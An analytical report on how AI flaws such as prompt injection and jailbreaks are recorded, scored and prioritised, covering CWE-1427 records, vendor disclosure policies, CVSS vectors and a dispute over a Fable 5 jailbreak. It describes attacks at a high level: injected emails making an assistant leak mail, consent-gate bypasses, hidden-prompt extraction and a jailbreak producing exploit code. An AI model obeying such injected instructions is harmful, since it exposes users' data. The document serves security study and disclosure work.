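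*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) covers a wider range of problems. Its researchers used keywords and a trained classifier to find 312,868 security-related discussions on GitHub and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fewer than 0.1% had a CVE identifier. Several discussions can concern the same flaw and some may concern none, so the total isn't a count of vulnerabilities that CNAs missed. But the researchers found problems in models and data as well as in software, and formal CVE tracking may overlook many of them.

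### What CNAs record as prompt injection

Very few AI-related vulnerability records are listed under CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection. GCVE listed 19 vulnerabilities under it in mid-October 2026, and another copy of the list on GCVE had 29 by mid-November. Vuln.today, a separate vulnerability database, showed 17 later that month. Six of the 19 vulnerabilities in the October list date from 2025, which is about 0.3% of the 2,130 AI-related records that Girnus and colleagues counted for that year.

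In a sample of 28 records from these lists, the affected product is never a model. The products include GitLab, Microsoft Edge, several programming tools and an agent that can run commands while managing films. A few records come close to naming a model:

- The record for Windsurf, a code editor, mentions that the flaw occurs with a model called SWE-1, but it lists the editor as the product.
- DeepSeek-Reasonix sounds like a DeepSeek model, but it is another developer's software, and the record attributes the flaw to a function in its code.
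- nnU-Net is a tool for building medical imaging models. Its flaw was in the project's automated handling of bug reports, which passed strangers' text to a Claude agent.

Most of the records describe faults that developers can repair in code. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools has three CVE identifiers from August to October 2026. After Amazon repaired the consent gate, an attacker could still bypass consent by sending the same kind of setting through another tool, and this required a second fix. The third flaw let a prompt turn off the masking of passwords and keys. In each case, updating the package was more dependable than training every model that might use it, which supports NVIDIA's view of such flaws.

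CNAs do not all apply the same standard. The security company VulnCheck assigned an identifier to a flaw in REMS, a monitoring product, that let a logged-in user read the assistant's hidden instructions. The record describes the instructions as useful for preparing further attacks but mentions no password or customer data. Under the test of direct exploitability, the flaw would probably count only as a contributing weakness. INCIBE applied a similarly broad standard when it assigned an identifier to the Millie chatbot for returning prohibited information.

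Suppliers also strongly influence the count. Of the 25 sampled records that name the CNA, 14 came from the product's own supplier. A supplier reluctant to publish records can therefore appear to have fewer flaws than a more open competitor.

### Why the count is too low

The CVE Program recommends using CWE entries but does not require it. MITRE added CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, only in late 2024, after analysts had published most of the records Maugeri studied. Analysts also sometimes choose another entry for a prompt injection flaw, as they did for EchoLeak.

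MITRE's guidance may discourage analysts from using CWE-1427 for some indirect prompt injection, where the injected instructions arrive in something like a web page or email instead of the user's own message. Under that guidance, a different entry may be needed when the product builds prompts from third-party sources it should not have trusted, as can happen in these cases. Yet at least five of the 28 sampled records describe indirect injection. If other analysts followed the guidance more strictly, they would have filed similar flaws under other entries.

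Some of the 29 records may be misclassified. One concerns an installer from Johnson Controls, a supplier of building equipment. An attacker who already has high privileges on the machine can make the installer load the wrong file. The record repeats the title of CWE-1427, but nothing in it suggests that a language model is involved, so somebody probably chose the wrong entry.

Many flaws in AI products also have nothing to do with prompts. MITRE's collection of AI-related weaknesses includes path traversal, an old mistake that lets an attacker use a crafted file path to get outside the folder a program is meant to use. vuln.today lists a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that let a malicious server inject commands through the responses of connected tools. The record is tagged as code injection and names Claude Code, not the Claude model.

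Inconsistent names make counting even harder. One Strands record lists the supplier as AWS, while the other two list Amazon. The CVE Program's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) describes a forum where participants complained about gaps in how records identify products. Those gaps also affect anyone trying to count flaws in AI products.

Hosted services are probably the largest omission from the CVE record. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* (2025) states that the company will generally assign identifiers for vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but generally not for problems on its own servers. Customers can't install a patch for a hosted service, so OpenAI can reasonably argue that they need a record less. But many people use AI models only as hosted services, and a researcher who relies on CVE would miss flaws that OpenAI fixed on its servers. The EchoLeak record shows that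 CVE can include such flaws when a supplier chooses to publish them.

### What AI vendors agree to receive

A flaw can enter the catalogue only after someone finds and reports it, and many AI vendors offer no obvious way to report one. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, researchers at the University of Edinburgh examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, using data up to August 2025. Of these vendors, 168 (64%) had some channel for reporting vulnerabilities, from an email address to a paid bug bounty, but only 48 (18%) explicitly mentioned flaws in AI.

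Those 48 vendors named types of AI flaw 140 times in their policies, and the researchers recorded whether each mention put the flaw in or out of scope. They reported that 91% of mentions of flaws in "AI systems" put them in scope, while 50% of mentions of flaws in "AI features" put them out of scope. These percentages don't show what share of vendors accept a flaw or how many real reports succeed.

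| Type of flaw in the policies | Mentions | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems, such as unauthorised access to data | 32 | 29 (91%) | 3 (9%) |
| AI models, such as prompt injection and model extraction | 58 | 40 (69%) | 18 (31%) |
| Jailbreaking alone, included in the row above | 11 | 3 (27%) | 8 (73%) |
| AI features, such as harmful output and hallucination | 50 | 25 (50%) | 25 (50%) |

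The researchers suggest that vendors readily accept AI flaws when their policies describe the security harm, which fits the view that existing definitions are adequate. But the 91% figure partly reflects how they sorted the mentions. They counted a flaw under AI systems when a policy defined it by the security goal it broke, and few security teams would refuse a report that a stranger could read customers' data. The same attack would count under AI systems if a policy refers to "access to other customers' accounts", but under AI models if it refers to "prompt injection".

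Eight vendors said they excluded some flaws because the reports showed too little impact. Five cited results that researchers could not reproduce, and only two argued that a flaw could not be patched. NVIDIA emphasizes the difficulty of fixing models, but these vendors seem to have been more concerned about whether a reported flaw did any harm.

The researchers also sorted all 264 vendors into three profiles. The 46 proactive vendors explain how to report AI flaws, though these reports don't always go through the security programme. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, give detailed guidance. Another 29, including NVIDIA, mainly add AI products or flaws to their ordinary policies. The remaining eight, including OpenAI, send reports about AI to a separate channel that offers no reward.

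The 115 silent vendors accept vulnerability reports but do not mention AI. They may still fix AI flaws. The code editor Cursor, for example, had no policy on AI flaws, but it patched one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection.

The name of the last profile, "restrictive", is a little misleading. The researchers found no reporting channel for 96 of its 103 vendors. The other seven explicitly reject reports about AI, and one of them describes its exclusion as temporary.

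A vendor that welcomes reports may still be unable to fix the flaw, because many applications run on another company's model. Someone who jailbreaks a bank's assistant might not know who trained the model or which company should receive the report. The researchers recommend that application vendors forward such reports or disclose whose model they use. About half of model providers mention AI flaws in their policies, compared with 17% of other vendors.

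### Jailbreaks at four AI companies

OpenAI treats a jailbreak as a safety matter. Its CVE policy excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities" and hallucinations, and OpenAI directs researchers to dedicated safety channels instead. OpenAI awkwardly calls the safety flaws vulnerabilities in a policy that prevents them from being recorded as such. Elsewhere, it has argued that they are not standalone problems it can fix directly.

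In 2025, the Edinburgh researchers found that Google's security programme excluded jailbreaks. Google argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. It has a separate reward programme for abuse risks, which may accept reports that don't qualify as security bugs. The argument about sessions would not hold if a customer used a jailbreak to raise an overdraft limit.

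Anthropic is more welcoming of reports about the safety of its Claude models. It invites them and has expanded its bug bounty to help improve its safeguards. It describes jailbreaking as getting around both "built-in security measures and ethical guidelines", which makes it partly a security problem and partly a safety problem. However, a company can pay for a report without assigning a CVE identifier or publishing a record.

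Microsoft is harder to classify. It publishes a table for rating the severity of flaws in AI systems, and its guidance covers attacks on the model itself, such as inputs altered to produce a highly unexpected result. Microsoft therefore treats at least some attacks on models as security problems, but the Edinburgh study doesn't report a specific rule from the company on jailbreaks that produce only text. Microsoft updated its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the study, so any comparison can quickly become outdated.

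The differences affect where researchers send reports and how much they earn. Of 33 bug bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same for them as for conventional flaws of equal severity. Nine generally paid more for AI flaws, and four paid less.

### What the lack of model records can show

If a CNA excludes jailbreaks, its records will contain none, however many jailbreaks work. The absence of models from the sample is therefore weak evidence that models have few vulnerabilities. Choosing CWE-1427 also makes models less likely to appear, because the entry is about how a product builds its prompts. A random sample of Maugeri's 670 adversarial records would be a fairer test.

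The records are better evidence for a narrower version of NVIDIA's position, that identifiers for applications are practical. When an injected prompt steals data or runs a command, CNAs can usually name the affected application and often a version that fixes the flaw. The records don't show that identifiers for models would be useless, because CNAs have rarely tried assigning them. Even CVE-2019-20634, a flaw that let attackers copy an email filter's classifier, lists the filter as the product.

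The evidence is mixed for the second position, that AI flaws fit the existing scheme. CNAs have recorded hundreds or thousands of flaws in AI products without a new catalogue. But some types of attack are underrepresented and analysts use CWE-1427 erratically, which shows that the scheme needs consistent use and published records from suppliers as well as suitable definitions.

The best evidence for a separate scheme is that vendors decline to handle some harms as security issues. In the Edinburgh study, discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of public AI incidents involving the vendors, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. News coverage probably inflates the 41% figure, because a chatbot's offensive answer attracts more attention than a server repaired without publicity. The gap is still large enough to suggest that vulnerability programmes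 would not accept complaints from many people harmed by AI.

According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the AI Vulnerability Database, a separate scheme, focuses on problems that arise during development and doesn't currently cover deployment. Its low count of 40 entries is therefore no more reliable a measure of all AI flaws than the 29 records under CWE-1427.

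Data on refused requests would be more informative. If CNAs published how many requests they received for identifiers for model flaws, and why they refused them, researchers could tell whether people rarely report such flaws or whether the rules exclude them. Vendors could help by publishing the number of jailbreak reports they receive through their safety channels, even if they kept the prompts secret.

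## Whether the labels distort what gets fixed first

Security teams have more flaws than they have time to fix, and they decide which to fix first largely with tools and rules that start from a catalogue entry. An AI flaw's label could therefore affect how soon anyone fixes it, even if the label is technically correct.

### How a label becomes a priority

The GitLab flaw that exposed a private discussion illustrates the usual sequence. Scanner makers can use the release numbers in its record, CVE-2024-3303, to write a check that alerts customers still running an old release. Many organisations then set a repair deadline based on the flaw's severity score. Bug bounties affect the process earlier, by encouraging researchers to look for the kinds of flaw that pay.

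The CVE identifier has the most influence because the later steps depend on it. For example, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days, so a flaw without an identifier gets no estimate. CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities also lists them by CVE identifier.

According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, CISA's directive BOD 26-04 replaced deadlines based on CVSS with Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision scheme that takes into account whether attackers are already using a flaw. A low CVSS score may therefore matter less to a US federal agency than it used to, but the agency still can't look up CISA's assessment of a flaw that has no record.

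Keller raised the concern that security teams will overlook flaws without identifiers. Identifiers for unfixable flaws could also take time away from repairable ones. Suppose a bank has 40 applications built on one chat model, and a CNA gives the model an identifier for being jailbreakable. That record could produce 40 alerts that the bank can't clear. An analyst who spent half an hour a month on each would spend 20 hours a month without making any application safer.

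The bank could avoid most of this work by reviewing the risk once for all 40 applications. But Spring and colleagues noted that many organisations require a prompt fix for anything with a CVE identifier. If the bank had such a rule, it couldn't rely on a single review, and the rule would cause as much of the problem as the CVE record.

### Scoring two AI flaws

An analyst using CVSS version 3.1 records each judgement about a flaw as an abbreviation in a string called a vector. AV:N means the attacker can attack over a network, AC:L that the attack isn't complicated, PR:L that the attacker needs an ordinary account, and UI:N that nobody else has to do anything. S:U means the damage stays within the part of the system that has the flaw. The last three items record the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high.

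| Case | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak returns forbidden text to its own user, and the analyst sees no security impact | `AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:N/A:N` | 0.0 |
| The same jailbreak, with a low impact on integrity | `AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:L/A:N` | 4.3 |
| An injected email makes an assistant send out private mail | `AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N` | 7.5 |
| The same injection, if an employee must first ask for a summary | The vector above, with `UI:R` (somebody else must act) in place of `UI:N` | 6.5 |

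For vectors like these, the score is the sum of an impact figure and an exploitability figure, rounded up to one decimal place. The jailbreak with a low impact on integrity has an impact figure of 1.41 and an exploitability figure of 2.84, which add up to 4.25 and give a score of 4.3. The injection that needs no help from an employee has figures of 3.60 and 3.89. If the impact is zero, the score is zero, however easy the attack is.

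The gap between 0.0 and 4.3 reflects the disagreement over whether a usage policy is a security policy. An analyst who thinks the user has only broken a content rule records no security impact. Another might argue that the user has corrupted the model's output, which is a loss of integrity.

CVSS measures damage to the affected system, so neither score reflects what somebody could do with the text. An explanation of cheque forgery and instructions for a chemical weapon would get the same score, because neither text damages the system. Even if the analyst rated the loss of integrity as high, the score would rise only to 6.5. A team that sorted its work by CVSS score would therefore deal with a leak of ordinary office mail before a jailbreak that could help someone kill people.

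The score for the injected email also depends on what counts as user interaction. If the attack works only after an employee asks the assistant for a summary, an analyst could reasonably count that request, which would lower the score from 7.5 to 6.5 and the rating from "high" to "medium".

GitLab's flaw has a CVSS score of 6.4, also medium. CISA's SSVC assessment in the same record lists no known exploitation but a "total" technical impact, a rating meant for flaws that give an attacker full control of the software or access to all its information. SSVC is more useful for setting a deadline because it separates how bad an attack would be from whether attacks are happening. But "total" seems too strong for a flaw that exposes the contents of a private discussion, so SSVC also depends on the analyst's judgement.

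### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning of a jailbreak. At the time, the industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners.

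Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of Amazon's report and imposed export controls on both models on 12 June.

The controls required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. The company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

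Anthropic argued that the jailbreak exposed no unusual capability. It found that many weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

Some people outside the company were also sceptical of the government's response. The software developer Willison (2026) feared that officials would ban any model that could help secure code. He quoted an argument that the prompts had worked because they were requests for defensive work, and that a model without this capability would be worse at fixing bugs. He also quoted an account that Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, to assess the White House's report on the jailbreak. She said the company was not paying her.

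The tests on weaker models are good evidence that the jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a lot to gain from the result. Its account also omits the government's assessment of the danger, so only one side of the dispute is well documented.

The tests also don't establish that the safeguards worked as intended. Anthropic described the behaviour as "routine defensive cybersecurity work", but its list of uses, published soon afterwards, included exploit development among the high-risk activities it expected Fable 5's filters to block. Demonstration code may not be usable in an attack, but it is closer to exploit development than to ordinary bug fixing.

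Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless in order to catch more of the dangerous ones, and it calls these extra blocks a safety margin. A user can therefore get past a filter without obtaining anything dangerous, and people may disagree about whether this counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company also rejected a separate claim by a hacker soon after the launch, saying it was not a real jailbreak.

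Anthropic responded to Amazon's report by training a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and the system passes these to an older model. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

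The company fixed the jailbreak in less than three weeks, and a CVE identifier played no part in its account of the fix. So developers don't always neglect flaws that lack identifiers, although few will ever have a government order as an incentive. If Anthropic was right about the weaker models, the episode may even show the reverse problem, because the company treated a minor flaw as urgent and made its product less useful to ordinary programmers.

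### Severity scales for jailbreaks

When the controls ended, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It had published an early draft by 3 July, when Mitchell (2026) reported on it in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Analysts score findings on four criteria.

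| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do the same with existing tools, including weaker AI models | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
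| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level, which analysts can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and record the finding as CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

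CVSS base scores are supposed to stay constant when attackers' tools improve. They also measure what the victim loses, whereas the CJS scale mainly measures what the attacker gains. The CVSS scores of 0.0 and 4.3 leave out that gain, so a jailbreak with either score could still be critical on the CJS scale. But the CJS draft covers only cybersecurity and would not help anyone rate a jailbreak that produces instructions for a chemical weapon.

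The rule on capability gain would also have decided the Fable 5 dispute in Anthropic's favour, since the company had found that weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic proposed the rule just after the government had taken the company's newest models off the market over this question, though that doesn't make the rule wrong.

Another problem is that the rule measures each model against what other companies already offer. If several developers weakened their safeguards, attackers could get dangerous help from many models, so a jailbreak of any one of them would add little to what attackers could already do. Each developer could then record its own jailbreaks as CJS-0 while the overall danger grew.

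Analysts using Anthropic's draft severity scale may raise a jailbreak's level if the developer has no quick way to mitigate it, while NVIDIA considers a flaw that nobody can patch a poor candidate for a CVE identifier. The two views are compatible because developers and governments use a severity scale to judge how worried to be, whereas a CVE record should help an administrator find and fix a problem.

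Resilient Cyber cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt. Developers can still block particular techniques, as Anthropic did.

Bug bounties may reward different flaws from those a developer considers severe. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a formula for scoring jailbreaks from 0 to 10, with a threshold for eligibility:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

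BV and BM are the shares of tested vendors and models on which the jailbreak works. RT reflects the range of subjects it works for, and FD reflects how dangerous the output is. A jailbreak with full marks for RT and FD scores about 6.7 if it works on one of five vendors and one of ten models, and 10 if it works on all of them.

On the CJS scale, the jailbreak that works everywhere could rank lower, because it may give attackers nothing they can't already get from other models. A researcher could therefore earn a bounty for a jailbreak that the model's developer rates as CJS-0. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic doesn't pay for reports to its disclosure programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, so even one rated critical would earn the researcher no money there. Researchers may warn other affected developers and publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

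Anthropic also excludes techniques that make Claude reveal its hidden instructions, because it publishes those instructions. VulnCheck, by contrast, gave the REMS flaw a CVE identifier, so a researcher could get a permanent public record for a type of finding that another company would not score.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, also proposed a rating system in November, modelled on CVSS. The system grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which resemble three of Anthropic's criteria.

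OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is broader and also covers problems such as poisoned training data and misaligned agents. It focuses first on the risks of AI agents. AIVSS was at version 0.8 when Resilient Cyber reviewed Anthropic's proposal.

Resilient Cyber argues that ratings on a jailbreak scale should depend partly on what the jailbroken model can reach, and that an independent body such as OWASP should run the scale so that AI companies don't control the ratings of their own products. Its author is a founding member of AIVSS and has a stake in the outcome, but the concern about self-rating is reasonable, particularly after the Fable 5 dispute.

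### Evidence on scanners and workload

In August 2026 Expel examined ten AI products and selected 33 CVE records with signs of exploitation. It then checked whether scanners from Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7 had published checks for them. Overall coverage was about 60%, ranging from 22% for Hugging Face's software to 100% for Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and Ollama, a tool for running models. So a flaw with a CVE identifier won't necessarily trigger an alert.

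Coverage was 94% for the 11 AI-related vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. Expel plausibly suggests that publicity about attacks prompts scanner makers to act. But attackers and scanner makers may also focus on the same popular products, in which case the listing itself would have little effect.

Expel may also have underestimated coverage. It counted only one family of Tenable's checks, and Qualys rarely makes the identifiers of its checks public.

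Expel's figure for exploitation is less reliable. Expel reports that 4.2% of AI-related records have evidence of exploitation and presents this as a finding about more than 1,250 records. The 33 records it selected as having such evidence are about 4.3% of the roughly 770 for the ten products, but only 2.6% of 1,250. Expel may also have left out records that qualified, since it selected exactly three for nine of the products and six for the other. But it counted published demonstration code and high EPSS scores as evidence, so attackers may never have exploited some of the 33 flaws.

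All 33 records concern software, and Expel says the relevant exposure for Claude lies entirely in tools such as Claude Code. The review therefore can't show what happens when a flaw in a trained model does or doesn't get an identifier. But it shows that even fixable AI flaws can go undetected when scanner makers don't act on their records.

Concern about crowding out depends partly on how busy security teams already are. At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, participants said automation had brought only limited relief from the growing number of reports. Some had missed repair deadlines, and several said the volume was forcing teams to fix flaws before assessing them.

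An inflated severity score can also push a flaw up the queue, even if the CNA has labelled the flaw correctly. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that reports written with AI can exaggerate severity, especially when a model produces a score directly. Models may do better when they judge each part of the CVSS vector against defined criteria.

These complaints were mostly about AI tools that find bugs in ordinary software, so they aren't direct evidence about identifiers for models. They do suggest that many teams have little time for alerts they can't clear. The evidence is also informal, since the organisers treated the polls as a beta test. Many participants received reports or assigned identifiers for a living, so they would notice a rise in volume before most people.

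Two speakers suggested ways to cope with the volume, but their suggestions don't work equally well for flaws in models. Chris Nims of Capital One said that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than it would take to fix it, so his company uses AI to write fixes and has people review them. This is sensible for a missing permission check, but if the flaw is that a model can be jailbroken, a bank can't end the debate with a quick fix.

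Ray Carney of Tenable distinguished between identifying a vulnerability and deciding how urgent it is. A CVE record establishes that a flaw exists, but organisations also need to know whether attackers can reach it and are using it. If organisations judged urgency this way, giving a model flaw an identifier would do less harm, because the identifier would not automatically create a deadline. But the record could still generate alerts, so scanner makers would need a way to mark a flaw as having no available fix.

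### How to measure the effect on repairs

Expel measured scanner coverage, and the CVE Program collected opinions, but neither compared repair times for flaws with and without identifiers. Such a comparison would be misleading unless the flaws were otherwise similar, because CNAs may be more likely to assign identifiers to serious flaws with an obvious fix, which developers would probably repair sooner anyway.

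A randomised trial could avoid this problem. Several CNAs could pool the AI flaws on which they had reached no clear decision. They would notify every supplier privately in the same way, then assign identifiers to a random half of the flaws at once and to the rest after 90 days. The trial would exclude any flaw that attackers were already exploiting. The CVE Program would have to approve the delay because, under its rules, CNAs should assign an identifier when in doubt.

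The researchers would record how long each supplier took to release a repair and how long its customers took to apply it. For flaws in models, they would need to define a repair statistically, for example as repeated attacks succeeding less than 1% of the time.

Suppose suppliers repair 50% of flaws without an identifier within 60 days, and 65% of flaws with one. Researchers would need about 170 flaws in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Because CNAs have recorded so few flaws as prompt injection, the trial would need many CNAs and probably reports from companies' safety channels.

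This trial would not detect crowding out, because an identifier for one flaw may delay the repair of a different one. To test for that, researchers could randomise security teams instead of flaws. They would send some teams alerts about unfixable flaws in models on top of their normal work, then compare how quickly teams with and without the alerts installed patches for conventional flaws. A third group could receive the same alerts marked "no fix available" and without deadlines, which would show whether any delay came from the alerts themselves or from rules that require prompt repair.

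A cheaper study could use the gaps in coverage that Expel found. If one scanner detects a flaw and another doesn't, only the first scanner's customers receive an alert. Researchers could compare how quickly the two scanners' customers install the patch, then subtract any difference in how quickly they patch flaws that both scanners detect. The scanner companies may already have much of the data. But the study would measure only the effect of an alert, and only for software with versions to check, so it would reveal little about jailbreaks in hosted models.
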